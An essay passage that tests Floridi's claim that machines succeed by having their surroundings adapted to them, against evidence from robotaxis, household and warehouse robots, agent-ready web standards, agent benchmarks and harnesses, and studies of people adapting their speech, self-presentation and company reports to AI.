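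All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help. California's data show that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state and stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. Rides with a passenger aboard averaged 4.25 miles, so most passengers would never notice. Still, the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, and it should have fallen if the cars' need for help were shrinking quickly. But two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the cars may have been driving on harder streets.

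Remote assistants supply some skill that the car lacks, as a dishwasher's owner does when loading the rack, but they can make mistakes. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the error.

### What the safety record covers

A driverless service's spread across cities proves little about its cars' ability unless they are also safe. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It reports a 95% reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or death.

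Waymo wrote this analysis about itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes enough detail for other researchers to repeat the comparison. Its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first of those studies found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Insurance claims provide a separate check, since they don't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

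The human benchmark includes an upward adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that the police never hear about. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters, instead of 82%. For deaths, 271 million miles is too short a distance for a reliable comparison, because American drivers have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

The types of crash that have become rarer suggest that the cars' ability explains much of their safety record. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They would also have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian, but they had 7. Robbins assumed that a full envelope for driverless cars would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road. Waymo's cars shared the road with all three and mostly avoided hitting them. The reduction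 was smaller for rear-end collisions, at 48%, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

The map and the restrictions also help reduce crashes. For example, a company can prevent crashes on flooded roads by keeping its cars off them. But nobody has published a comparison of the same cars with and without their maps to show how much the maps help.

### Trouble on the simplest roads

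Freeways have no crossings, cyclists or pedestrians, their lanes are wide, and everyone travels in the same direction, so they should be the easiest roads for a machine. If low variation makes a task suitable for machines, as Floridi's examples suggest, Waymo's cars should have done better on freeways than in the middle of San Francisco.

In 2026, they did worse. Waymo suspended all its freeway rides in May because of problems in construction zones, though its cars kept driving in cities. In June, it recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp closure signs and into freeway works, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway service from the end of July. On 20 November, Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that the company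 had stopped it again because of emergency vehicles as well as construction zones. Ten days later, Waymo recalled its entire fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

Freeway driving is simple until a road crew closes a lane and replaces the usual layout with cones and temporary signs. The car's map is then out of date, and at 65 mph there is little time to correct a mistake. City streets have many small irregularities, but cars usually meet them at lower speeds, and a car that can't interpret what it detects can often just stop. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so the failures are a small share of the total, but they were serious enough to close the service. The company's comparison with human drivers doesn't include freeways.

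This is the best evidence for Floridi in the record of driverless cars. The cars failed where a familiar setting changed without warning, as a robot arm fails when a worker moves the part. An envelope could help here too. The US Department of Transportation supports a standard format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, in which road authorities can publish the location of roadworks as they begin and end. If every crew reported its work promptly, a car could receive notice of a closed lane before reaching it. The data would also help people using navigation apps, and nobody would have to give up any part of the road.

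### Governments that alter roads

Some governments change roads with automated vehicles in mind. The December 2023 edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's manual of road signs and markings has a new part on such vehicles. Its recommendations include lines at least six inches wide on freeways, where the minimum used to be four, and clearer markings where an exit lane splits off. Cameras can follow wide, continuous lines more reliably, but so can tired drivers and drivers with poor eyesight. This makes the wider lines a doubtful example of enveloping, since they are only partly for the machines, which can already drive without them.

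China has gone further. In July 2024, its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of what it calls "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Roadside cameras and radar collect information about traffic, and radio transmitters send it to passing cars. A camera on a lamp post can detect a child behind a parked bus before any sensor on the car could, which gives the car information it couldn't get by driving more skilfully.

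The trials don't show that driverless cars need such roads. Chinese robotaxis carry their own cameras and lidar, much as Waymo's do, and Waymo reached its present size without roadside equipment. Researchers could measure how much the equipment contributes by running the same cars on the same streets with the transmitters on in some weeks and off in others, then comparing the number of sudden stops, requests for help and crashes.

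Cost may matter more than need in deciding whether to change roads for driverless cars. A city pays for roadside sensors by the kilometre, however many cars use them, but a manufacturer has to fit sensors to every car. If thousands of driverless cars used every kilometre, it might be cheaper to put some of the sensors on lamp posts and sell simpler cars. Floridi's forecast, which was about driverless cars as a commodity, could still come true in this way. The services that exist in late 2026, however, succeed because of the cars' ability, detailed maps, limits on their use and some human help, and changes to the road have contributed very little.

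### Laundry machines and humanoids

The laundry machines Floridi had in mind were Effie and FoldiMate. Effie was a cabinet meant to dry and press damp clothes that the owner hung inside. FoldiMate was a folding machine about the size of a washing machine. Neither became an ordinary appliance. FoldiMate's maker showed prototypes at trade fairs and closed in 2021 without putting the machine on general sale. A Japanese rival, Seven Dreamers, went bankrupt in April 2019, a month after Floridi's editorial appeared. Its wardrobe-sized Laundroid used cameras and robot arms to fold clothes, taking several minutes per garment.

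Price and bad luck may partly explain these failures, and Floridi did warn that such machines might be expensive or work poorly. But folding is also harder than washing to do inside a box, because a folding machine has to start with a shirt the right way round. A washing machine can tumble clothes in any position, since water and detergent reach them all. FoldiMate had the owner clip each item to the front of the machine. That left the owner with much of the work, including the difficult part, which is finding the shoulders in a heap of cloth.

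Floridi's other household example, the robotic lawnmower, has changed since he chose it. Many newer models have no border wire because they can locate themselves by satellite, cameras or both. The owner still has to define the edge of the lawn, but does so on a map in a phone app, so an informational envelope has replaced a physical one.

Humanoids and similar robots have become much more capable than TEO. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American company, showed wheeled robots with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. They put dishes in a sink and straightened bedding without anyone first preparing the room, though not every attempt succeeded. This result is important for the rival view because Floridi thought machines would avoid having to deal with unfamiliar homes.

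A demonstration is still very different from a product that can do the housework every day. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores the robot hadn't learned, the owner could book a session in which an employee operated it remotely. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it that autumn, an employee controlled it in every task she saw. With this kind of help, the owner's home needs little alteration mainly because a person is doing the seeing and the thinking.

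The best-documented paid jobs for humanoid robots have been in factories and warehouses. Figure, a Californian manufacturer, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. A robot took each part from a rack and placed it in a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded it. Agility Robotics said the same month that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. Both figures come from the companies and don't show how often a person had to step in.

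In both jobs, the robot handled the same few objects in the same place. Its human shape let it use racks and conveyors at human height, which saved some rebuilding, but the customers gave it work that engineers had already made regular. These robots succeeded because they had moderate ability and worked in a structured place. They had not yet proved worth their cost in homes, which are less regular. So far, Floridi's scepticism about household androids has held up better than his confidence in laundry boxes.

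### The warehouse floor

Amazon's robotic warehouses are a clear case of people rebuilding a place for robots. Robots bring the shelves to the workers, instead of having workers walk along aisles of fixed shelves to collect each item in an order, as they do in older warehouses. Amazon bought Kiva, the company that made the system, in 2012. The system's basic layout divides the building in two.

One part is a fenced floor for robots only. Four-legged shelves stand there in tight blocks, and flat robots drive underneath, lift them and carry them away. Each robot finds its position by reading codes fixed to the floor at regular intervals, and central software assigns the routes so that robots don't collide. The robots don't need to recognise a shoe or a kettle, because they move numbered shelves from one square to another.

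People work at stations around the edge. When a robot brings a shelf, a screen shows the worker which item to take and from which compartment. The worker finds the item, picks it up and puts it in a box, and the robot takes the shelf away. The robots therefore do the travelling, while people do the recognising and gripping. If something falls on the robot floor, an employee can fetch it while wearing a vest with a transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down or stop.

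By July 2025, Amazon said it had deployed a million robots of all kinds across more than 300 sites. Loke calls preparing a site for robots "terraforming", after the idea of making another planet habitable, and suggests that shopping centres could install beacons to help robots find their position. In 2019 he expected that robots would not soon be versatile enough to work outside settings designed for them, and for warehouses he was largely right. A company that owns the building, keeps the public out and moves millions of similar boxes can recover the cost of a special floor, but a shopping centre usually has less to gain.

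Warehouse robots have also become more capable. In 2022, Amazon introduced Proteus, a robot that moves carts through areas where people walk and needs no fence. In 2025, it presented Vulcan, an arm with touch sensors that can push items aside in a crowded compartment to make room for another. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores and would signal a person for help with the rest.

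Neither robot has made the fenced floor obsolete. Langlois argued that narrow machines would remain good investments even after broader ones existed, and the warehouse supports his argument. A robot that could walk down an aisle and take a kettle from an ordinary shelf would still need the aisle, while moving shelves can be packed together. Vulcan works at a station on the edge of the robot floor, where the shelves come to it.

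## Whether software agents need a changed web

Designers lay out websites for people, who look at the pictures, read the small print and click on whatever looks like a button. A software agent booking a flight can either cope with these pages or use something built for machines. Adding a file to a website costs far less than rebuilding a road, so if machines usually succeed through enveloping, enveloping should be spreading quickly online.

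### The web of data

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, proposed a change of this kind in the 1990s, called the Semantic Web, in which pages would carry labels that programs could process. A concert page, for example, would label its date and venue in a format common to all websites. Supporters promised that software agents would then move from page to page and carry out sophisticated tasks, without needing AI as advanced as the Star Wars robot C-3PO.

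In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi argued that this promise mixed up two projects. He called the first, getting computers to understand what web pages mean, "a well-defined mistake", because nobody could do it without solving the central problems of AI. The second was a more modest web of data, described by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Common formats would let programs combine material from different databases. Floridi preferred to call this the "Machine-readable Web", and expected it to work for standardised material such as an online shop's film catalogue. The labels in such a catalogue are an informational envelope.

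Floridi thought the web would go on relying on people for anything that required understanding. Users of the photo-sharing site Flickr tag pictures with words they choose. When he searched it for "New York", "Winter" and "Statue of Liberty", the results included a person dressed as the statue and a boat named after it. The software couldn't distinguish these from the statue itself, although anyone looking at the pictures could.

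Language models have since taken over much of this work. A current model can find the date and venue on an ordinary concert page without labels, and can usually tell a statue from a boat. Agents can now carry out tasks across web pages, as supporters of the Semantic Web hoped, but mainly because the machines became more capable. In 2014 Floridi saw no foreseeable technical solution, and he underestimated what machines would be able to do with unlabelled pages, whether or not they understand them.

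Labels are still useful. A concert date written as 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and a label in a standard format removes the doubt. A simple program can also search a million labelled pages with a tiny fraction of the computation a language model would need to read them.

### Two ways to use a website

An agent can use a website through the same pages people use. It receives a picture of the page or its underlying code, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives the updated page. Alternatively, it can use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another. To find flights, for example, it sends the two cities and the date and gets back a list, without filling in a search form.

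In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) describe problems with giving agents either screenshots or a page's code. A screenshot leaves out anything hidden, such as the options in a closed drop-down menu. The code contains those options, but also a lot that only affects how the page looks. It can run to more than a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers pay for. At $2 per million tokens, reading a million-token page at each of 20 steps costs about $40.

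That is an extreme case, and developers can filter the code first, but it shows why an interface might pay for itself. If an API could supply what the agent needs in 2,000 tokens per step (an invented figure), the 20 steps would take 40,000 tokens and cost 8 cents.

Agents that work from a website's code have another weakness. If the owner rewrites the site in a newer framework, visitors may see no difference while the agent receives unfamiliar code.

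An API avoids these problems but usually offers fewer actions than the page does. It may supply a list of shoes but have no command for sorting them, so the agent has to go back to the page. It may also block an agent that sends too many requests. Lù and colleagues also warn that an agent with a powerful access key can bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that protect a person's account on the page.

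Agents can do better when they use both APIs and the browser. Lù and colleagues discuss a hybrid agent by Song and colleagues that alternated between the two on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, and beat a browser-only agent by more than 20 percentage points. But the models in that experiment are now old, and the advantage may be smaller for models that handle screens better.

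### What developers are building

The most prominent project for the machine route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It gives AI assistants a standard way to use outside services such as databases, workplace chats and collections of code. A request goes through five steps:

1. Someone sets up a server for the service, with a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs.
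2. A program inside the assistant, called a client, fetches the list and passes it to the language model.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the name of a project and its owner.
4. The client sends the request in a fixed format, and the server carries it out and replies in the same format.
5. The client passes the reply to the model, which chooses what to do next.

The protocol relies partly on an envelope and partly on the model's ability. The format of the messages is fixed, but the model works out what a tool is for from a description in ordinary language. Developers therefore don't have to write separate code for every pairing of an assistant and a service. They can still define similar tools differently. Lù and colleagues give the example of GitHub and GitLab, two sites that host code. A tool for fetching a file from GitHub may require the project's name and owner,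 while the GitLab equivalent requires an identification number.

A second project is llms.txt, a file that the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed in September 2024. It gives language models a plain-text guide to a website, because a whole site may be too long for a model to process at once and the site's code is hard to turn into readable text.

Other developers want to put the machine interface into the page itself. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents VOIX, a framework that lets a website declare which actions an agent can take, so that the agent doesn't have to work them out on each visit. Early tests suggest that developers can learn it quickly. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP, a browser standard with a similar purpose, through a W3C community group.

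Finally, programmers write instruction files for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md. Such a file sits in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, and explains how to run the tests or which style to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites the AGENTS.md project's own count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories with these files.

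*Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)*, by Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025), cites more than 8 million weekly downloads of MCP's development kits. That shows a lot of activity among developers, but it is weak evidence of how much of the web has changed, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. The paper also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, have adopted llms.txt. Neither fact shows how often agents use these aids, or how much worse they would do without them.

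### Floridi's case for optimising the web

Floridi and his co-authors think website owners should adapt their sites for agents, much as they already do for search engines. They call this "agentic AI optimisation", link it directly to enveloping, and ask whether the infosphere is ready for agents. They recommend labelled data, well-documented APIs and pages that load quickly.

Floridi and colleagues expect a virtuous cycle in which better-prepared websites make agents more useful, more people use agents, and website owners gain a stronger reason to prepare their sites. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study in which real web pages contained thousands of elements, too many for the language models of the time to process directly. They also cite a model called Gorilla, which produced fewer false statements about APIs when it had access to their documentation.

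Both studies support the claim that good surroundings help agents. Floridi and his co-authors go further and call optimisation "essential", which is harder to defend now that agents can do many tasks on ordinary pages. It may be essential for some tasks, such as payments, where a bank has to verify that the customer authorised the agent and can't rely on a button click alone.

Lù and colleagues propose a more thorough change, a new kind of interface that works the same way on every website. An agent could request small versions of images instead of downloading a 100-megabyte gallery, and it would need the user's confirmation before deleting an account. The interface would also keep track of the agent's progress through a task. An agent that had already received a list of white shoes in the right size could have the site sort them by price, whereas with MCP it has to request the whole list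 again in a different order.

Lù and colleagues also propose a queue that limits how many agents can use a site at once, so that pages don't slow down for human visitors. This gives website owners a reason to build the interface even if they don't care how well agents perform. But Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so they describe what such an interface might achieve without testing it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) again proposes redesigning the web for agents.

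### Long tasks on an ordinary screen

If the screen were the main obstacle, we would expect agents to fail because they click in the wrong place or misread a menu. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) provides evidence on this from 108 computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must submit an expenses claim by following instructions in a PDF, using an old-fashioned claims website, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and looking up an employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the task.

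The best agent in June 2026, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Its average score was 54.8% with partial credit for correct steps. The same model had reached 83.5% on an earlier version of the test, where a typical task took a person about two minutes. OpenAI launched a newer model in September and describes it in *GPT-6 Astra* as the world's best at using computers, so the top score has probably risen since.

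The agents usually failed because they forgot conditions in their instructions, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed because of basic screen control. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

A machine-readable web could prevent some of these failures. If the employee's details were in a labelled database, the agent wouldn't have to search an old report for them. An interface could also alert it to the new email. But no format for web pages will make an agent ask about an ambiguous receipt, and an agent that forgets a spending limit when working through a screen can also forget it when using an API.

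The test may also make the ordinary web look easier than it is. The researchers built their own copies of 31 web services, partly because real websites change their layout and block automated visitors. An agent that can use the copies could still fail on the live sites.

Some developers now let agents use both the screen and text commands. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that clicks and types on screen in OSWorld 2.0 and can also run text commands to search files and process long documents. The benchmark's main official results come from agents that typically use only the screen, so a fair comparison would need to test the same model with and without text commands. Newer tests are also starting to mix methods. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine screens, text commands, code and browsers.

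### Instructions that coding agents follow but may not need

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether files such as AGENTS.md help coding agents. They used 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less-known ones whose developers had added such a file. Four agents attempted the tasks without a file and with an AI-written one. On the less-known repositories, the agents also attempted the tasks with the developers' files.

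The files made little difference to the agents' success rate. AI-written files lowered it by 0.5% on the popular repositories and 2% on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes were small enough to be chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. AI-written files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% or more, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

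The agents failed to benefit even though they followed the instructions. They used uv, a program that manages software packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving many more problems. Descriptions of how the repository was organised didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

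An earlier study did find that agents worked faster and used fewer tokens with such files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that that study didn't control for whether agents received the file all at once or in pieces as needed.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Python projects. Python is a very common programming language, and the models had probably learned about its usual tools in training. Instruction files could be more useful for rare languages or for a company's unusual rules. But for ordinary Python tasks, the files don't meet the stricter definition of an envelope, because the agents do about as well without them.

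### Two harnesses for the same games

A harness is the software around an AI model that feeds it information, manages its memory and carries out its actions. It can matter much more than an instruction file. The clearest demonstration is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

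OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving the model with a record of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI ran the games again with a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced long records with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

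The foundation then tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games that it doesn't fully publish. Its Standard harness lets a model keep notes of its own choice, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises long conversations. The results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which lists them by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
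|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's preferred arrangement, the Provider Adapter, than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper and faster. On the games Astra solved under both arrangements, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

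A harness can also raise the score of another company's model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents harness and 30.16% with the official one. Strands Agents was testing its own harness, so this result deserves more caution than the foundation's comparison.

### Whether a harness is an envelope

These results strongly support Floridi if the harness is part of the model's surroundings, because people greatly raised the scores by changing what was around the model. But if the harness is part of the agent, the results support the opposite view, because an agent coped with unfamiliar games that nobody had altered for it.

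One way to decide is to compare the Provider Adapter harness with a robot arm's equipment. The arm's motors and controller go with it to a new factory, while the clamps and fence stay behind. The harness is like the controller in that it goes with the model from game to game, and nobody has to prepare the next game for it.

The comparison with people also suggests that keeping the model's reasoning is not an envelope under the stricter definition, which requires that a person can manage without the aid. ARC Prize's human players had no notepad, but they could remember why they had made each move. A player who forgot her reasons as soon as she moved would struggle too, so keeping the model's reasoning gives it something people already have.

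Other harnesses could contain envelopes. If a developer wrote a map of each maze into the software, the map would be an envelope, like a mower's border wire. It would not be one if the agent drew it. Similarly, in another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own programs for a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The games are still very different from the open web. Nothing in them changes until the player moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The foundation acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In Floridi's terms, they have constitutive rules, like chess, although Astra had to discover the rules of its games, while AlphaZero was given the rules of chess. A near-perfect score shows that an agent can learn an unfamiliar closed system, but not how well it would handle an expenses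 claim that changes halfway through.

### Pages that suit both people and machines

Machine-friendly design can help people too. Browsers turn each page into an accessibility tree, a simplified list of headings, buttons and form fields that screen-reading software can speak to blind users. Lù and colleagues note that some agents use the same tree. If a button shows only a picture of a magnifying glass, a developer can add the hidden label "search" so that both a blind shopper and an agent can find it. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in 2025, it advised website owners to add such labels so that its agent could use their sites better.

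Blind people needed these labels long before agents did, but many owners didn't add them. If agents bring in paying customers, owners will have a commercial reason to do so. But labels that are enough for an agent may not be enough for a blind shopper. An agent can make up for a missing label by looking at a screenshot, so a shop that tests its site only with capable agents could easily overlook missing labels.

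Documentation for people and machines also overlaps. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to put in an agent's instruction file only what isn't already in the README, the usual introduction for human programmers. An unusual testing command belongs in one of the two files, and a new colleague would need it as much as an agent would.

Website owners use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out unwanted programs. The puzzles have become harder as agents have improved, and Lù and colleagues warn that they now create barriers for legitimate human users. This harm doesn't count as drift from human needs, since owners make the puzzles to stop machines rather than to help them work. A separate entrance for agents might even reduce the need for CAPTCHAs, provided that unwelcome agents couldn't pretend to be people.

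Floridi and his co-authors worry about what happens when people stop seeing web pages. People using a search engine still choose from a list of results, but an agent may give its user a single recommendation, based on material that another AI system wrote to attract agents. No person then writes or reads that material, so absurd claims about a hotel, for example, might go unnoticed. The authors hope that competition will favour agents that explain their recommendations, and that users will be able to challenge them.

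A website owner can reduce this risk by giving people and agents the same well-labelled page instead of building a separate version for machines. A traveller who doubts an agent's recommendation can then check the text it relied on. Lù and colleagues suggest a related design where an agent's actions also appear on the ordinary page, so the user can watch and step in.

When agents and people share a page, its owner also has more reason to maintain it. Suppose a hotel receives 95% of its bookings through agents. If the agents use a separate interface, a fault in the ordinary booking form affects only the other 5%, and the hotel may take weeks to repair it. If they use the same form, the hotel could lose nearly all its bookings until it fixes the fault.

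## Whether people change themselves to suit AI

People are part of a machine's environment too, and they can change to suit the machine. A hotel that wants bookings from software agents can add labels to its web page, and a guest who wants an answer from a voice assistant can speak more slowly. Some of these changes are harmless adjustments that take little effort and end when the person stops using the machine. Others are gaming, in which people improve what the machine measures but not what it is supposed to measure, as a pupil does by learning exam tricks. People's habits or values may also change, and stay changed even when they aren't using the machine.

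### People as parts of the machine

Floridi's example of people becoming part of a machine is the website visitors who deciphered scanned words for a system called reCAPTCHA. They were also helping to digitise books. The system recorded a reading as correct if several people typed the same word.

Floridi gives another example from the 2012 American presidential election. The candidate Mitt Romney mentioned Big Bird, a *Sesame Street* character, when he promised to cut funding for public broadcasting. People who then searched Twitter for "Big Bird" wanted political comment, and Twitter relied on human evaluators to recognise this. Its engineers later wrote that "humans are core to this system".

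Waymo's driverless taxis can't move if a passenger leaves a door open. Euronews (2026) reports that Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash are running a pilot programme in Atlanta that notifies DoorDash drivers when a nearby taxi needs its door closed. One driver shared an offer of $6.25 for the job plus $5 for proof of completion, according to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open*. Fortune (2026) reports pay of up to $24.

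The DoorDash driver who closes the door is part of an envelope even under the stricter definition. Waymo arranged the help for the car, the car can't leave without it, and a human taxi driver could close the door herself. But the DoorDash driver knows what the job is and can turn it down, and closing a door is unlikely to change her habits. The work may also be temporary, since the companies expect future Waymo vehicles to have automated doors.

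### Speaking to voice assistants

Voice assistants lead people to change their behaviour, at least briefly. Cohn and Zellou (2021), in *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech*, compared how 53 people spoke to Amazon's Alexa and to a human partner in scripted conversations. They spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa. The researchers also staged moments when Alexa or the human misheard a word. Participants then repeated themselves more loudly and slowly, in much the same way for both.

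This resembles the way people talk to someone who is hard of hearing. The experiment didn't test whether the change in participants' speech lasted, but people adjust their speech to different listeners all the time, so a lasting effect seems unlikely.

Some speakers have to slow down or repeat themselves more often than others because speech recognition systems make more errors with their speech. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

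### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

A job applicant has a reason to change what she says as well as how she says it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that participants tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI assessor rather than a human one. The research included twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025).

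The researchers had predicted this because people tend to think of machines as purely rational processors of facts, with no emotional intelligence or intuition (PsyPost, 2026). Applicants therefore emphasise the qualities they expect a machine to value.

The number of studies makes this good evidence that people change how they present themselves. It doesn't show that anyone became more analytical, or that the change lasted beyond the assessment. Applicants were also responding to beliefs about AI that may have been wrong. Suppose a hospice uses software to find volunteers who are good at comforting people. An applicant who hides her warmth because she thinks it won't improve her score could lose the place to someone less suitable.

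The hospice could tell applicants what the software looks for. That would correct the mistaken belief, but it would also help applicants who aren't warm to pretend that they are. New laws that require organisations to disclose when AI assesses people have a similar drawback. They protect applicants from secret judgements but also prompt them to change their behaviour.

### Company reports written for machines

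Companies have changed their financial reports in ways that suit machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Investors increasingly use software to read these reports and decide what to buy or sell. The researchers estimated how many of a company's readers were machines by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in large batches.

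They first measured how easily software could process each filing, for example by extracting its tables and numbers. When expected machine downloads were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values typically vary), machine readability was higher by 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. Other downloads had no clear effect. The researchers regard this kind of adjustment as harmless or even welcome, since formatting a table clearly doesn't mislead anyone.

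Changes in wording are more questionable. Software can estimate a report's tone by counting negative words. For years, researchers used a general-purpose word list from Harvard, which counted words such as "liability" as negative, although in finance they are often technical terms. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for finance, which became the leading one for algorithms.

Cao and colleagues used the new list as a natural experiment. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends in their use of words from the two lists. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers cut back on words in the new list more than the other companies did, but there was no such difference for words in the Harvard list. Companies in general came to avoid words such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

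The effect was modest: after 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an additional fall in negative words of about 5% of their average level. The result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, so a run of better news is unlikely to explain it. Companies adjusted their tone more if they needed to raise money and less if they faced a greater risk of lawsuits. This pattern fits the idea that companies were gaming the software and that the risk of lawsuits partly restrained them.

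Companies kept adjusting as the software improved. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. Companies with more AI-equipped investors then reduced the negative tone that BERT detects. Managers of companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, which software can analyse. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

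### Habits that outlast the machine

The clearest evidence of a lasting change comes from Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), who ran five studies with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI system became more willing to reject unfair offers. They remained more willing in a later session, when they knew that their answers would no longer train it.

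This habit outlasted its original purpose, although the study covers only one game over a short period. The participants were also trying to make the AI fairer rather than giving in to its limitations, and insisting on fairness may be a good habit to acquire.

Language models may also affect how people talk. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed about 280,000 videos from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. After ChatGPT was released, speakers more often used words that are unusually common in its output, such as "delve". Speech is better evidence than writing here, because a writer can paste in a model's text. But some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts written with a model's help, so the study doesn't show how many had picked up the words as a habit.

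*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States completed writing tasks about culture. When an AI model suggested words as they typed, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans', in content as well as vocabulary. For example, an Indian writer who accepts a bland phrase about a festival may leave out the details that would have made the description her own.

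The experiment measured what people wrote with AI suggestions, not how they would write later without them. The change also differs from enveloping, because the software would have worked just as well if participants had ignored its suggestions. It would therefore fail the first condition in the test for drift from human needs, which covers only changes people make so that a machine can work. The Indian writers are more like H in Floridi's parable when H is lazy and accepts A's way of doing things because that takes less effort than insisting on another.

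### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Developers often retrain their systems on new data about people who have already adapted to the old system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this loop mathematically. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

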